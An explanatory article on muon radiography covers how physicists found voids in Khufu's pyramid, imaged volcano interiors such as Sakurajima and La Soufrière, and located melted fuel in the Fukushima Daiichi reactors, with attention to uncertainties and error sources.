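KEK moved its detector 2.9 m. A move of that size shifts an object 20 m above the detector by about 8° in its view, and an object 45 m above it by less than 4°. Two spaces that overlap in the first image therefore separate in the second, and the one that shifts less is further away. Nagoya made the same kind of comparison with films at two positions, and placed the centre of the void 40 to 50 m above the floor of the Queen's Chamber.

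The height is much less certain than the direction. For a small error δ in the difference between the two tangents, the error in the height is about δ × h²/b. At a height h of 45 m, with detectors a distance b of 2.9 m apart, an error of 0.01 shifts the estimated height by about 7 m. Placing the detectors further apart would reduce this error, but there are few places to put them in a pyramid's rooms and passages.

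Views from outside help most with this problem. CEA's lines of sight entered from the north and crossed those from the Queen's Chamber at a wide angle, so a small error in the direction of either line moved the crossing point only slightly. CEA saw an excess at the position expected from the two Japanese groups' lines of sight. If a pocket of low-density stone just above the Queen's Chamber ceiling had caused the excess recorded there, CEA would have seen no excess in the core of the pyramid.

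### Predicting the count for solid stone

Nagoya and KEK each simulated a pyramid that was solid apart from its known rooms and passages, then compared the simulated muon counts with the measured counts in every direction. They used the same method as Alvarez, with better surveys and faster computers.

Such a simulation depends on the assumed density of the stone and the formula for the incoming muons. For its later study of the corridor, the Nagoya group tried nine versions of the formula with five densities from 1.8 to 2.6 g/cm³. It kept the pair that best matched its muon counts away from the corridor, and the density in that pair was 2.2 g/cm³. CEA's group tried six formulas and saw the corridor with all of them. The one that best fitted its data was the same one the Nagoya group kept.

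Even with the best formula, CEA's simulation of the area around the corridor matched the data only to within 15 percent, except toward the summit, where there were few muons. That margin is larger than the excesses of 5 to 11 percent that KEK had measured for the large void. A void can still stand out because its edges are sharp, while the simulation's errors vary gradually across the image.

The Nagoya group divided the image into narrow slices and rescaled the simulation in each slice to agree with the data outside the corridor. This removed any broad mismatch between the simulation and the data while leaving the corridor visible. However, rescaling would also remove a void that filled the region used for comparison. Alvarez's correction for a gradual change in sensitivity from north to south had the same weakness, so both methods suit narrow voids better than wide ones.

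In 2017 CEA's group also looked for the large void without subtracting a simulated pyramid. The muon count changes smoothly across a strip of the image as the thickness of stone changes, and a void adds a bump to this curve. The group fitted the curve and the bump together. The Grand Gallery produced a bump in the expected place, which suggests the procedure worked, and the new void produced another.

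This check is useful because a faulty model had been the main source of false chambers in Khafre's pyramid. Nagoya and KEK both relied on a model of the same pyramid, seen from the same room, so an error in the model could have misled both. A fit to the raw counts avoids that error, which is the most plausible way both groups could have been wrong about whether the void exists. However, a sudden step in the pyramid's outer surface could also make a bump in the counts, and the size of a void is hard to work out without a model.

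### What the void might be

The muon data did not determine the shape of the void. It might be level or sloped like the Grand Gallery, and the team published drawings of both versions. It might also be one space or several close together. The team was wary of calling it a room or a chamber.

The void's slope is hard to measure because it depends on the heights of the two ends. A void 30 m long that sloped at the gallery's 26° would rise 13 m. To distinguish it from a level void, the team would have to know the height of each end to within a few metres, which is difficult with detectors a short distance apart. Several small rooms in a row are equally difficult to distinguish from one long space, because muons scatter in the stone and blur the image by about a metre at such distances.

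Some Egyptologists disputed that the team had found anything of interest. Zahi Hawass, a former antiquities minister, headed the scientific committee the ministry had appointed to review the work. "They found nothing," he told the *New York Times*, as quoted in Axios' *Hidden "void" found in Egypt's Great Pyramid* (2017). He said that the builders had left gaps in the stonework, that experts had known of such gaps for at least two decades, and that the paper offered Egyptology "zero". Mehdi Tayoubi, who co-directed ScanPyramids, replied that the team was now sure that the void existed and was big, but admitted that nobody knew what it was.

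The two sides were partly answering different questions. The muon data support the team's claim that there is a large void. Small gaps scattered through the pyramid would lower its average density, but the simulations already use an average. Such gaps would not produce a band of excess muons at least 30 m long with ordinary stone on either side. A gap as large as the Grand Gallery would also be far larger than the spaces masons leave between blocks.

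Hawass's objection is stronger on the void's purpose. Muon imaging detects only missing mass, so it cannot distinguish a burial chamber from a space that the builders left to relieve the weight on the gallery's roof, or one they used during construction and then sealed. It also cannot show that the space is empty, because a region twice as tall and half filled with rubble would let the same number of muons through to detectors below. The 2017 result therefore establishes a large deficit of stone in a known part of the pyramid, but other evidence is needed to determine the void's purpose.

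### The corridor behind the north face

The second discovery was smaller and much easier to check. Huge limestone beams, which archaeologists call the Chevron, lean together in pairs to form a gable on the north face, above the original entrance. Elsewhere in the pyramid, the builders used gables like this to keep the weight of the stone off a room or passage, but nobody knew of any space directly behind this one that would need protection.

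The first sign of a hidden void came in 2016, from three emulsion films in the descending corridor, the sloping passage that leads down from the original entrance. Over 67 days, the films recorded more muons from above than expected. The excess seemed to come from a void at least 5 m long, running north to south.

To measure the void, the Nagoya group placed more films along the descending corridor, which passes directly beneath it. They fixed others in three narrow hollows in the wall of a tunnel that tradition credits to the caliph al-Ma'mun, which gave a view of the void from the side. The views from below were best for measuring its width and length, and those from the side for its height and slope. During 2019 the films in the descending corridor were exposed for 79 to 211 days, depending on position, and those in the tunnel for 272 days. One set under the void recorded 95 million tracks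 in 172 days.

CEA brought three gas telescopes into the pyramid in October 2019. They drew about 50 watts and sent their data to France over a mobile phone link, with an antenna just below the Chevron. By the end of November, the data showed the general shape of the corridor, including both ends. The Nagoya group had to develop its films before it could see any results, and the pandemic then prevented it from exchanging the films installed that November. Over about 140 days of stable running, CEA's telescopes collected more than 116 million muons. The void contributed about 15 to 60 extra muons an hour, depending on the instrument.

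Both groups found an excess far above 10 sigma, enough to measure the void as well as detect it. They modeled it as a rectangular box with seven parameters: width, height, length, three position coordinates and slope. They simulated boxes of different sizes and positions and used chi-squared to find the one that best matched the counts. CEA's group located the two ends by drawing lines from five instruments and calculating where they crossed. This was the same principle used for the large void, but with more viewpoints and much shorter distances.

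The two groups analysed their data separately. Their results were as follows.

| | Nagoya (emulsion films) | CEA (gas telescopes) |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 2.02 ± 0.06 m | 1.87 ± 0.11 m |
| Height | 2.18 ± 0.17 m | 1.86 ± 0.12 m |
| Length | 9.06 ± 0.07 m | 9.23 ± 0.48 m |
| Distance from the face of the Chevron to the north end | 0.84 ± 0.05 m | 0.45 ± 0.22 m |
| Offset to the west of the descending corridor | 0.03 ± 0.04 m | −0.07 ± 0.11 m |
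| Altitude above a reference point on the Chevron | 0.72 ± 0.13 m | 1.34 ± 0.53 m |
| Slope | −0.3 ± 1.5° | −1.9° (+7.2°, −4.7°) |

Both groups describe a level corridor about 9 m long and 2 m by 2 m in cross-section, almost exactly above the descending corridor. Their largest disagreement is over the position of the level corridor's north end, and it is only 1.7 sigma.

CEA's group also tested its analysis for bias. They simulated a corridor 2.00 m high and 1.50 m wide, analysed the output as if it were real data, and recovered 1.95 m and 1.47 m. Changing the assumed density of the pyramid from 2.2 to 2.0 g/cm³ changed the measured height of the real corridor by only 10 cm. When they combined their images into a rough three-dimensional picture without using a model of the pyramid, the corridor appeared in the right place.

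The Nagoya group also noticed a faint excess of muons along both sides of the corridor, equivalent to about 0.6 m of empty space. It could come from real gaps or from a zone of loose debris, and the group could not determine which from the films.

Procureur and colleagues also found no continuation of the corridor to the south larger than 1 m by 1 m, a negative result of the kind that Alvarez's team had insisted on. A narrower passage could have escaped both groups, so they could not entirely rule out a link to the large void. The size limit is believable because the films in al-Ma'mun's tunnel also detected the descending corridor, a known passage of about 1 m by 1 m.

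### Confirmation by camera

Since the corridor begins less than a metre behind the face of the Chevron, methods that cannot reach far into stone could also detect it. Teams from Cairo University and the Technical University of Munich examined the area with ultrasound and with ground-penetrating radar, which records the echoes of radio pulses. Both methods detected the corridor. The teams later measured the stone's electrical conductivity, which changes where there is a void, and combined images from three of the methods in a 2025 paper.

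In 1974, radio pulses failed to cross about 80 m of limestone in Khafre's pyramid, but the radar at the Chevron had to pass through only one layer of beams.

Nile News' *مشروع «ScanPyramids» يواصل أبحاثه العلمية بهرم خوفو* (2026) reports that in 2023 the team passed an endoscope no more than 8 mm thick through openings between the stones and filmed the corridor, which nobody had seen for about 4,500 years. The pictures show an empty passage with a gabled ceiling. The muon analysis had assumed a flat ceiling, but Procureur and colleagues had pointed out that a gable would not change the average dimensions.

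The camera footage is the clearest test of muon imaging against direct observation. It showed a corridor where two groups had located one. The muon data came from 2016 and 2019, years before anyone could see into the corridor, and the paper that gives the dimensions still describes exploration as future work, so the physicists could not have adjusted their answer to fit the footage.

The test was easier than the search for the large void, though. Muons of about 5 GeV could reach even the deepest films in the descending corridor by the shortest route, whereas a muon needs more than 50 GeV to reach the Queen's Chamber from directly above. The physicists studying the corridor therefore had far more muons, and their detectors were much closer to the target. Their accuracy of a few centimetres is a poor guide to the accuracy to expect through 100 m of stone.

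A confirmed discovery is evidence that a strong muon excess, seen by different detectors from several sides, indicates a real void, but it does not show how often the detectors miss one. Measuring that in a pyramid would require opening parts where the detectors had found nothing, which no antiquities authority is likely to allow. Tests on structures with known voids, such as mines and tunnels, are more practical.

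### The large void since 2017

No camera has reached the large void. Tayoubi said in 2017 that access seemed very difficult. In March 2023, The National's *Big void at the core of Giza's Great Pyramid* reported that the void had gone largely unstudied since its discovery because it lies in the centre of the pyramid. The radar and ultrasound that worked at the Chevron are of little use at that depth, and an endoscope would need a hole tens of metres long.

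*Tomographic Muon Imaging of the Great Pyramid of Giza* (2022) describes the Exploring the Great Pyramid Mission, a plan to detect more muons using telescopes outside the pyramid that would be much larger and about 100 times as sensitive as the earlier equipment. The telescopes would view the pyramid from nearly every side and try to measure differences in density within the stonework as well as voids. Views from the east and west would be especially useful for determining whether the large void is level or sloping, because the difference would be clear from the side.

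ScanPyramids has turned to sound instead. When a sound wave travelling through stone meets a pocket of air, nearly all of its energy bounces back. Sensors on the face of the pyramid can record the echo, and the delay gives the distance to the void. This measurement would be independent of the muon data, which are weakest on distance. But the pyramid consists of millions of separate blocks, and every joint between them can also reflect or scatter sound.

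Preparations go back at least to 2025. The entry *202525* in the equipment records of GFZ, a German geoscience centre, lists 24 geophones (ground-vibration sensors) for a project to image the region around the void between 27 October and 18 November of that year. Thomas Schumacher of Portland State University led the project, with Christian Grosse of the Technical University of Munich.

Hawass had meanwhile changed his tone. In November 2025 the former minister said that a forthcoming discovery could fundamentally change the history of ancient Egypt. He described a 30 m corridor inside the Great Pyramid, detected with modern instruments, that apparently led to a sealed structure. Müller (2026), in *ScanPyramids-Projekt setzt Untersuchungen in der Cheops-Pyramide fort*, notes that this description would fit the large void, although Hawass did not name it. By 1 December 2026 he had not announced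 the discovery. Without published measurements, his claim does not add to the evidence from 2017.

On 22 November 2026 the antiquities ministry said that a team from Cairo University and the Technical University of Munich was making acoustic measurements on the faces of the pyramid. The team aims to determine the position and dimensions of the large void more precisely, without drilling. The ministry gave no results and no date for them.

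## Looking through volcanoes from the side

CEA's telescopes outside the Great Pyramid relied on muons arriving at a large zenith angle. Imaging the inside of a volcano also requires such muons, because nobody can put a detector beneath a magma conduit. The detector stands on the mountain's flank, or on safer ground a few kilometres away, and points slightly upwards at the summit. These muons enter the far slope, cross the mountain almost horizontally and come out on the near side. Their number gives the opacity along each line of sight. Dividing the opacity by the length of rock, which a terrain map supplies, gives the average density along that line.

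A detector beside a volcano can image only the part of the mountain above its own level, because a line that slopes down from it never reaches the sky. Carbone, Gibert and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment of muon radiography at Mt Etna (Italy)*, list this among the method's main disadvantages, along with the need for rock no more than a few kilometres thick. Thickness is often the stricter limit, because a volcano widens towards its base and the lines closest to horizontal cross the most rock. For La Soufrière de Guadeloupe, a Caribbean volcano, Lesparre and colleagues calculated path lengths from tens of metres near the summit to about 800 m at the base. Over that range, the muon intensity falls from 10 to 0.01 per square centimetre per steradian per day. A telescope with an acceptance of 20 cm² sr in each direction would count 200 muons a day near the summit and one every five days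 near the base.

Horizontal muons are also scarce. Nishiyama, Miyamoto and Naganawa (2014), in *Experimental study of source of background noise in muon radiography*, put them at between a tenth and a hundredth of the number of vertical muons. But that comparison covers all energies, and muons energetic enough to get through thick rock are more common at a slant than from overhead. At 70° from the vertical, Lesparre and colleagues expect an intensity of 0.09 to 0.11 behind 550 m of La Soufrière's light rock, which has an opacity of 1,210 metres of water equivalent. By the calculation in the first section, the intensity behind the same opacity straight overhead would be only about 0.06. Imaging from the side is slow mainly because the paths through rock are so long.

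### What five sigma would cost at La Soufrière

La Soufrière's lava dome is about 500 years old and very uneven, with masses of solid lava embedded in rock that hot water has altered. Volcanologists want to know where the solid lava is because its position affects how a flank might collapse. Lesparre and colleagues considered a 100 m wide body of solid lava with a density of 2.7 g/cm³ inside altered rock with a density of 2.2 g/cm³. Along a 550 m path, the body adds 5,000 g/cm² to an opacity of 121,000 g/cm², or about 4 percent. This lowers the muon intensity by about 11 percent, from 0.09 to 0.08 with one formula for the incoming muons.

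With an acceptance of 20 cm² sr, the feasibility condition gives an exposure of 37 to 50 days at one sigma, depending on the formula. This is a weak standard. In 45 days the telescope would record about 81 muons in that direction without the body. The body would remove nine of them, which is the same size as the chance variation in a count of 81.

Five sigma requires 25 times the exposure that one sigma does, or 925 to 1,250 days. In that time the telescope would record about 225 fewer muons than the roughly 2,000 expected, against a chance variation of 45. The table also shows the exposures for an acceptance of 250 cm² sr, which Lesparre and colleagues considered about the most that a helicopter-carried telescope could have on rough ground.

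| Significance | Acceptance 20 cm² sr | Acceptance 250 cm² sr |
|---|---|---|
| One sigma | 37 to 50 days | 3 to 4 days |
| Three sigma | 11 to 15 months | 27 to 36 days |
| Five sigma | 2.5 to 3.4 years | 74 to 100 days |

The larger telescope would have planes 1.6 m across, and at that acceptance each of its directions could be about 10° wide. The smaller telescope could also save time by giving up detail. Its directions are about 3.6° apart, and a body 100 m across and 500 m away covers 11°. Adding up the muon counts from the directions that cross the body would shorten the exposure several times, but the body would then appear as a single patch with no visible shape.

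An empty chamber measuring 23 m along the line of sight would lower the opacity by as much as the lava body raises it. The exposures in the table are therefore also rough estimates of those needed to find a void of that size behind half a kilometre of low-density rock.

### A summer on Etna

Carbone and colleagues took a telescope of this type to Etna in Sicily in the summer of 2010 to test it in harsh conditions and check whether they could match the high data quality that earlier studies had claimed. Etna is about 3,350 m high and 40 km across at the base, far too large to image whole, so the team chose the Southeast Crater, a cone near the summit that is 240 m tall and 500 m wide at its base.

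The telescope stood on the cone's southern slope, about 650 m from its top, where the other summit craters blocked little of its view. It had two 80 cm square planes of scintillator bars, set 170 cm apart, and pointed 17° above the horizontal. Lines through the middle of the cone cross about 500 m of rock. Given the telescope's acceptance of about 10 cm² sr, the team expected a month of counting to resolve opacity differences of 3 to 5 percent at one sigma. If the cone had a density of 2 g/cm³, a region half as dense as its surroundings would have to be about 50 m across to show up.

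The measured muon attenuation did not match the prediction. The team attributed most of the discrepancy to false tracks, recorded when low-energy particles happened to hit both planes at once. They subtracted a simple model of this noise. The corrected image has regions with more muons than expected and regions with fewer, and the team says only that these may be related to features inside the crater. The image is weak evidence about the crater because it depends on the accuracy of the noise model.

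### Particles that make rock look less dense

False tracks are the main source of error in sideways muography. Very few muons cross half a kilometre of rock, so even a small number of stray particles from the same direction can match their number. These particles always add to the count, so they make the mountain look less dense than it is, just as a void would.

Some of the strays are electrons and positrons from showers that cosmic rays create in the air. When two particles from one shower hit different planes of the telescope, the software can join the hits into a track that seems to come from the volcano. To reduce these false tracks, Kusagaya and Tanaka (2015) used seven detector planes at Usu, a volcano in northern Japan, and accepted only hits along a straight line. Unrelated particles rarely line up across seven planes, so the noise fell by more than a factor of ten compared with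 two planes.

Other strays are real muons that never crossed the mountain. A low-energy muon can graze the slope, scatter off it at a different angle and reach the detector as though it had come through the rock. Gómez, Gibert and colleagues simulated this process in *Forward scattering effects on muon imaging* (2017). It affects only muons below about 5 GeV that arrive within a few degrees of the surface, but it can deflect them by as much as 25°. Identifying the type of particle does not help, because the signal also consists of muons.

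Gómez and colleagues applied their simulation to La Soufrière and to a 17 m high burial mound in Greece. Scattering had a significant effect only at the volcano, probably because the rock there is thicker. Scattering takes place at the surface, so thicker rock reduces the genuine signal but not the number of scattered muons.

Even a modest share of strays could hide the lava in the example above. If one in ten detected muons is a stray, the count is 11 percent too high, which is enough to cancel the 11 percent drop from the lava. Without the lava, rock with a true density of 2.2 g/cm³ would look like 2.1. Like other systematic errors, this one does not shrink with a longer exposure.

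Particles can also enter the telescope from behind. The back of a telescope aimed up at a summit points down, often into the open air of a valley. *Effects of upward-going cosmic muons on density radiography of volcanoes* (2013) describes how muons created or scattered in this air can travel slightly upwards and pass through the telescope in the wrong direction. Precise timing can reject these muons by showing which plane they hit first. The Etna telescope could not do this because it treated hits within 10 nanoseconds of each other as simultaneous, and a muon needs only about 6 nanoseconds to cross the 170 cm between the planes.

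At Wudalianchi, a volcanic field in northeast China, these errors ruined the density measurement. The physicists used a lead plate to stop some low-energy particles, but scattered muons and muons arriving from behind the detector remained. *Experimental density radiography of Wudalianchi volcano with cosmic ray muons* (2020) states that the calculated density was too low to have any physical meaning. The team published only relative densities, which showed that the top of the volcano was denser than the bottom.

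### Filtering by momentum

Slow particles scatter more easily than fast ones, so a detector can be used to identify them by making them scatter again. Nishiyama and colleagues tested this at Showa-Shinzan, a lava dome beside Usu. They placed two emulsion detectors 500 m west of the summit for 168 days, from November 2011 to May 2012. One was a stack of four films. The other had 20 films, with nine 1 mm lead plates between them. Lead deflects slow particles measurably but barely deflects fast muons, so the team discarded tracks that bent too much.

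In this test, the plain stack accepted particles with momenta above about 0.2 GeV/c, and the stack with lead accepted those above 2 GeV/c. (For a fast muon, the momentum in GeV/c is nearly equal to the energy in GeV.) Both detectors faced the same mountain for the same time, so any difference in the particle flux they measured had to come mainly from particles between the two thresholds. Nishiyama and colleagues found that particles below 2 GeV/c cause significant errors in the density, and concluded that every muography detector needs some way to separate particles by momentum.

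In their simulation, 23,512 of 100,000 muons sent into a quartz wall 100 m thick came out on the other side. Of these, 628 had turned by more than 0.1 radian, or about 6°, and would have appeared in the wrong part of an image. About 90 percent of the 628 emerged with less than 2 GeV/c, so a threshold of 2 GeV/c would remove most of the badly deflected muons and few of the others. It would also remove most shower particles, since electrons and positrons are about a third as numerous as muons at a few hundred MeV but only a hundredth as numerous at 2 GeV.

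Filters cannot correct a wrong prediction of how many muons arrive. The formulas for the incoming flux are based on data from different instruments and places, and a group in Florence estimates that this causes errors of up to 10 percent (HUN-REN Wigner Research Centre for Physics, *Muographers 2026 Book of Abstracts*, 2026). The group is building a portable magnetic spectrometer to measure the flux beside a muon telescope while the telescope is running, and hopes to reduce the error to below 5 percent.

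Some newer surveys are at an early stage. At Vesuvius, near Naples, the MURAVES experiment is imaging the summit cone. Its presentation at the same June 2026 conference described the software that turns raw signals into muon tracks and links each result to the software version that produced it, so that others can reproduce it. In Taiwan, physicists plan to place three detectors around Mount Qixing to produce its first three-dimensional density map. The first detector began stable recording in late 2025, and the team was installing the second on the opposite side in 2026.

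### Comparing one exposure with the next

Many of these errors matter less when the aim is to detect change. A fixed detector records the same terrain through the same imperfect planes month after month, so constant errors largely cancel when physicists subtract one image from another. Each image needs twice the exposure, however, because the difference contains the chance variation of both. Changes in the atmosphere and in the detector do not cancel, so physicists check for them by monitoring part of the mountain where they expect no change.

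Hiroyuki Tanaka's group at the University of Tokyo produced the first series of images of this kind at Satsuma-Iwojima, a Japanese island volcano, and saw magma rise in its conduit during an eruption in 2013. The longest-running work is at Sakurajima, also in Japan, which erupts up to a few hundred times a year from its Minamidake and Showa craters. The University of Tokyo and the Wigner centre in Budapest have run a muon observatory there since 2017. Its first gas detector had planes 80 cm square, and it now uses ten similar systems 2.8 km from the craters.

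*Magma migration beneath the active craters of Sakurajima volcano* (Oláh, Nakamichi and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from October 2020 to February 2024. Each image took six months of counting and had pixels about 60 m across at the craters, but the images covered only the top 120 m of the conduits. Rock thickness set this limit. The detectors stand 150 m above sea level and the floor of Showa crater is at about 700 m, so the detectors' horizon is about 550 m below the crater floor.

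The images appear to show material moving from one side of the summit to the other. Between January 2021 and March 2022, the mass beneath the two Minamidake vents fell by 15 to 20 million tonnes, while the mass beneath Showa rose by about 10 million. From November 2022 the mass beneath Showa rose again, and that crater erupted from February to August 2023. The mass beneath it fell by about 15 million tonnes between May and August. The mass in a reference region away from the vents did not change, which is good evidence that the shifts did not come from a drift in the whole instrument.

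The size of the shifts is harder to explain. Ten million tonnes of magma with a density of 2.5 g/cm³ would occupy 4 million cubic metres. Oláh and colleagues cite an estimate of about 24 m for the radius of Showa's vent. A conduit that wide would have to be over 2 km long to hold that volume, but only 120 m of the conduit is in view. Most of the added mass must lie outside it, perhaps in the crater floor or the surrounding rock, unless errors specific to that part of the image account for some of the increase.

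Satellite radar provides a partial check. The team used radar measurements of the ground rising and falling to estimate the position of the pressure source below. The source moved east during 2021 and then rose to about 350 to 450 m below the crater floor by the time Showa began erupting. The direction and timing fit the muon data. The depths come entirely from the radar, because muons cannot reach that far.

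At Mount Unzen in Japan, Oláh's group found that lobes of lava from past eruptions are less dense than the rest of the volcano, a sign of weakness that could lead to landslides. But when they compared the muon data with rainfall, they found no sign that rain was making the slope unstable during the study period.

### Forecasting eruptions

Satellites can detect a volcano swelling, but swelling is an unreliable warning of an eruption. Oláh and Tanaka (2025), in *Toward joint muography and ground deformation monitoring for volcanic unrest assessment*, cite a survey of 198 volcanoes in which about half of those with moving ground went on to erupt, compared with about one in ten of those without. Radar also cannot easily distinguish fresh magma from trapped gas. Muon imaging is sensitive to mass, so it could help tell the two apart.

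At Sakurajima, Oláh, Gallo and colleagues (2023) found in *Muon imaging of volcanic conduit* that the density beneath the crater rose while the ground was swelling and fell while it was sinking. They argue, plausibly, that dense, stiff magma plugs the conduit during quiet periods, trapping pressure below, and that eruptions later clear the conduit. From October 2019 to May 2021, the density beneath Minamidake and the number of eruptions had a correlation of −0.66, so the crater usually erupted less when the density was high. The relationship weakened afterwards.

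Some researchers draw ambitious conclusions from such results. *Muography as a new complementary tool in monitoring volcanic hazard* argues that muon data, combined with other methods, could give an early indication of a possible eruption. In HUN-REN's *Hungarian Researchers Use Cosmic Rays to Reveal How Multi-Vent Volcanoes Work*, a member of the Sakurajima team calls the findings a major step towards better predicting eruption sequences at volcanoes with several vents.

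Direct tests have been less encouraging. Researchers trained machine-learning programs on daily muon images of Sakurajima to predict whether it would erupt the next day. The programs had a sensitivity of about 0.75 and a false rate of about 0.2, which Oláh and Tanaka consider inadequate for a forecasting system. They blame sparse data gathered over short periods.

The usefulness of such a forecast also depends on how often the volcano erupts. Suppose the programs correctly forecast three-quarters of eruption days and raise a false alarm on a fifth of quiet days. If the volcano erupts on half of all days, they would give about 38 correct alarms and 10 false ones in 100 days. If it erupts on one day in ten, they would give 7 or 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones. Most volcanoes erupt far less often than Sakurajima, so most alarms at those volcanoes would be false.

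The increase in mass beneath Showa before the 2023 eruptions was not used as a forecast either, because the team analysed the data afterwards. Even with immediate analysis, a six-month image begun in November 2022 would not have been complete until the end of April, almost three months after the eruptions started. Oláh and Tanaka report that the density beneath Showa also rose in January 2019 and August 2021, but the crater did not erupt either time. They suggest that the gas pressure was too low to break the plug. They may be right, but the muon data alone would still have given two false alarms before 2023.

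Oláh and Tanaka therefore limit the method's present role to assessing volcanic activity over several months. They combined muon density, ground movement and sulphur dioxide emissions into an unrest index, which rates a volcano's activity against its own past. The index rates September 2019 to December 2020 as minor unrest, but this does not test its predictive power, because the team used the high readings from those months to define that level. In *Assessment of Vulcanic Unrest at Sakurajima volcano with Muon, Ground Deformation* (2026), Oláh, Nakamichi and colleagues say they plan to feed the index into models that estimate the probability of an eruption.

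## Locating melted fuel in the Fukushima reactors

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to find out where the fuel had gone before it could plan to remove it, but radiation kept people away from the reactors themselves. Physicists found part of the answer with muon detectors placed beside the reactors and pointed slightly upwards, as at volcanoes. Uranium fuel is very dense, so an intact core appears dark in a muon image. A core that has lost its fuel lets more muons through, as a void does.

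A reactor is easier to image than a volcano because it is much thinner. KEK calculated opacities of 20 to 80 metres of water equivalent across the Unit 1 building, which a muon can cross with only 4 to 17 GeV. The teams also had the plant's drawings, so they could predict how many muons would pass through an undamaged reactor in each direction.

KEK first tried the method on an undamaged reactor at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. According to *Imaging the Inner Structure of a Nuclear Reactor by Cosmic Muon Radiography* (2019), detectors outside the building showed that the core held no fuel and that a cluster of heavy material lay in the fuel storage pool. The physicists later imaged the cluster in three dimensions.

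### The empty core of Unit 1

Gamma rays at Fukushima were a new problem because they set off scintillators at random, which can produce false tracks like those at volcanoes. KEK tested a small detector on the site inside iron boxes of different thicknesses and chose 10 cm of iron, which let through about 3 percent of the gamma rays in KEK's simulation. *Investigation of Unit-1 Nuclear Reactor of the Fukushima Daiichi* (Fujii, Hara and colleagues, 2020) describes the two telescopes that KEK then built. Each had three pairs of crossed scintillator planes 1 m square and weighed 20 tonnes with its iron box.

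One telescope stood at the north-west corner of the building, 36 m from the centre of the reactor, and the other stood on the north side. They counted from 12 February to 19 May 2015. KEK then moved one of them to the middle of the north side, where it counted from 25 May to 7 September. These dates come from IRID's *原子炉内燃料デブリ検知技術の開発* (2015), the final report of the International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning, which ran the project. (The introduction to the KEK paper puts the start in February 2014, but the rest of the paper agrees with IRID.)

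The first result came after 26 days. TEPCO's *Reactor imaging technology for fuel debris detection by cosmic ray muon* (2015) shows an image from the north-west in which the edges of the reactor vessel and its containment are visible but the core contains no dense lump. The image from the north showed a dense object that could have been in the core or behind it. TEPCO therefore drew lines of sight from both telescopes through the dense spots and found that they crossed in the fuel storage pool and nowhere in the core. It announced that no lump of fuel larger than about 1 m remained where the core had been.

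With three months of data, IRID could compare its measurements more finely with predictions based on the building's design. It predicted the share of muons that would get through a core containing fuel and water, fuel alone, water alone or neither. From the north-west, where the pool hardly overlaps the core, the measurements fitted the prediction for an empty core at every height. The fit was worse from the two northern positions because fuel in the pool lay behind the core, but the muon count still rose towards the middle of the core, as it would if it were empty.

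IRID also tested the method on the storage pool, where TEPCO knew the fuel's location. It divided the pool into 1 m cubes and calculated which densities would reproduce the images from all three detector positions. The result matched the real arrangement where the fuel filled a large area without gaps, but not always elsewhere. IRID concluded that the method could resolve objects of about 1 m.

Fujii and colleagues also estimated weights. They compared the opacity through the core with the opacity through a strip beside it, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. The core had held about 160 tonnes of fuel assemblies, but they found only 22 tonnes, with an error of about 23 tonnes. The same method gave 32 tonnes for the structures above the core, although the drawings implied 72. The accident should not have changed the weight of those structures much, so the team treated the 40-tonne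 difference as a systematic error. The estimate for the core is therefore very rough, but an error of that size is far too small for the core to have been intact.

### Why the bottom of the vessel stayed hidden

The Unit 1 images became unclear towards the horizon. IRID found that they were reliable only above about 7°, which corresponds to a height of 4.4 m above the telescope at the reactor vessel's distance of 36 m. The bottom of the vessel was about 3.3 m above the telescope, or about 5° above the horizontal, so the images were unreliable for roughly the lowest metre of the vessel.

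The few muons that arrive near the horizontal have too much energy to be useful. KEK placed iron in front of a detector at its own laboratory and found that 60 to 70 percent of the muons arriving within about 6° of the horizontal could pass through 9.5 m of iron. Solidified fuel debris has a density of about 6 to 8 g/cm³, similar to or slightly below that of iron, and the Unit 1 vessel is only 4.8 m across inside. Even a vessel bottom full of debris would therefore have stopped too few muons to show up clearly.

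Much of the molten fuel could have run down to the floor of the containment, which is below ground level and so hidden from detectors on the surface. At Hamaoka, another Japanese nuclear plant, Nagoya University's group avoided this problem by placing emulsion films in the second basement of the Unit 2 reactor building, which gave a view of the bottom of the containment. Morishima, Nishio and colleagues (2016), in *原子核乾板を用いた透過型ミューオンラジオグラフィによる浜岡原子力発電所2号機格納容器下部の観測(その2)*, say that the same view at Fukushima would probably require digging deep into the ground to install the detector.

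### Unit 2 and its undamaged twin

Nagoya's group and Toshiba examined Unit 2 with emulsion films. Workers could carry the films in by hand and leave quickly, which limited their exposure to the building's high radiation. The apparatus was about 50 cm square and 1 m high and stood for about three months in a corridor of the turbine building next to the reactor.

The group placed an identical set at Unit 5, a reactor of the same type and nearly the same size whose fuel was undamaged. Comparing the two images made an accurate simulation unnecessary, because an error in the formula for incoming muons would affect both in the same way. Morishima (2017), in *宇宙線ミューオンによる大型構造物の非破壊イメージング*, reports that the core region of Unit 2 held less material than that of Unit 5 and that at least 70 percent of the core had melted. Nuclear Engineering International reported a range of 70 to 100 percent when the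 group announced the finding in September 2015.

In 2016, KEK used a much smaller telescope at Unit 2, designed to image lower in the reactor. Fujii, Hara and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of the Status of Unit 2 Nuclear Reactor*, explain how they halved the width of the detector planes to 50 cm without losing sharpness. They built each plane from two layers of 1 cm bars, offset by half a bar, so that they could locate a muon passing through both layers to within 5 mm.

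Radiation around the buildings had fallen by then, to about 100 microsieverts an hour at the chosen spot, a fifth of the level at Unit 1 the year before. The telescope also accepted a track only if all eight layers recorded it, which rejected most random flashes. A container of 2 mm aluminium with two 2 mm sheets of lead was therefore enough shielding. The whole instrument weighed 270 kg and could stand right against the west wall.

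From this position, the bottom of the vessel was just visible. TEPCO's *The Detection of Fuel Debris inside the Unit 2 Reactor* (2016) puts the telescope 26 m from the reactor and the vessel bottom 3.7 m above it, at an elevation of about 8°. Muons arriving below 7 or 8° were unusable, so the view extended no more than about half a metre below the vessel.

KEK gives the exposure as 17 March to 17 September 2016, during which the telescope recorded about 7 million muons. TEPCO's *Locating Fuel Debris inside the Unit 2 Reactor* (2016) gives the start date as 22 March, and its results use data up to 22 July.

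The image showed a distinct dark area at the bottom of the vessel but none in the core. Fujii and colleagues estimated weights from the image in two ways. They first used the drawings to calculate the weight of everything in front of and behind the vessel, and subtracted it. They then compared the vessel with a strip beside it, as at Unit 1. The two methods gave 49 and 17 tonnes in the core, which had held about 175 tonnes of fuel assemblies and control rods. If all of the remaining material were fuel and rods, between 72 and 90 percent of the core would be gone, which agrees well with the result from Nagoya's films.

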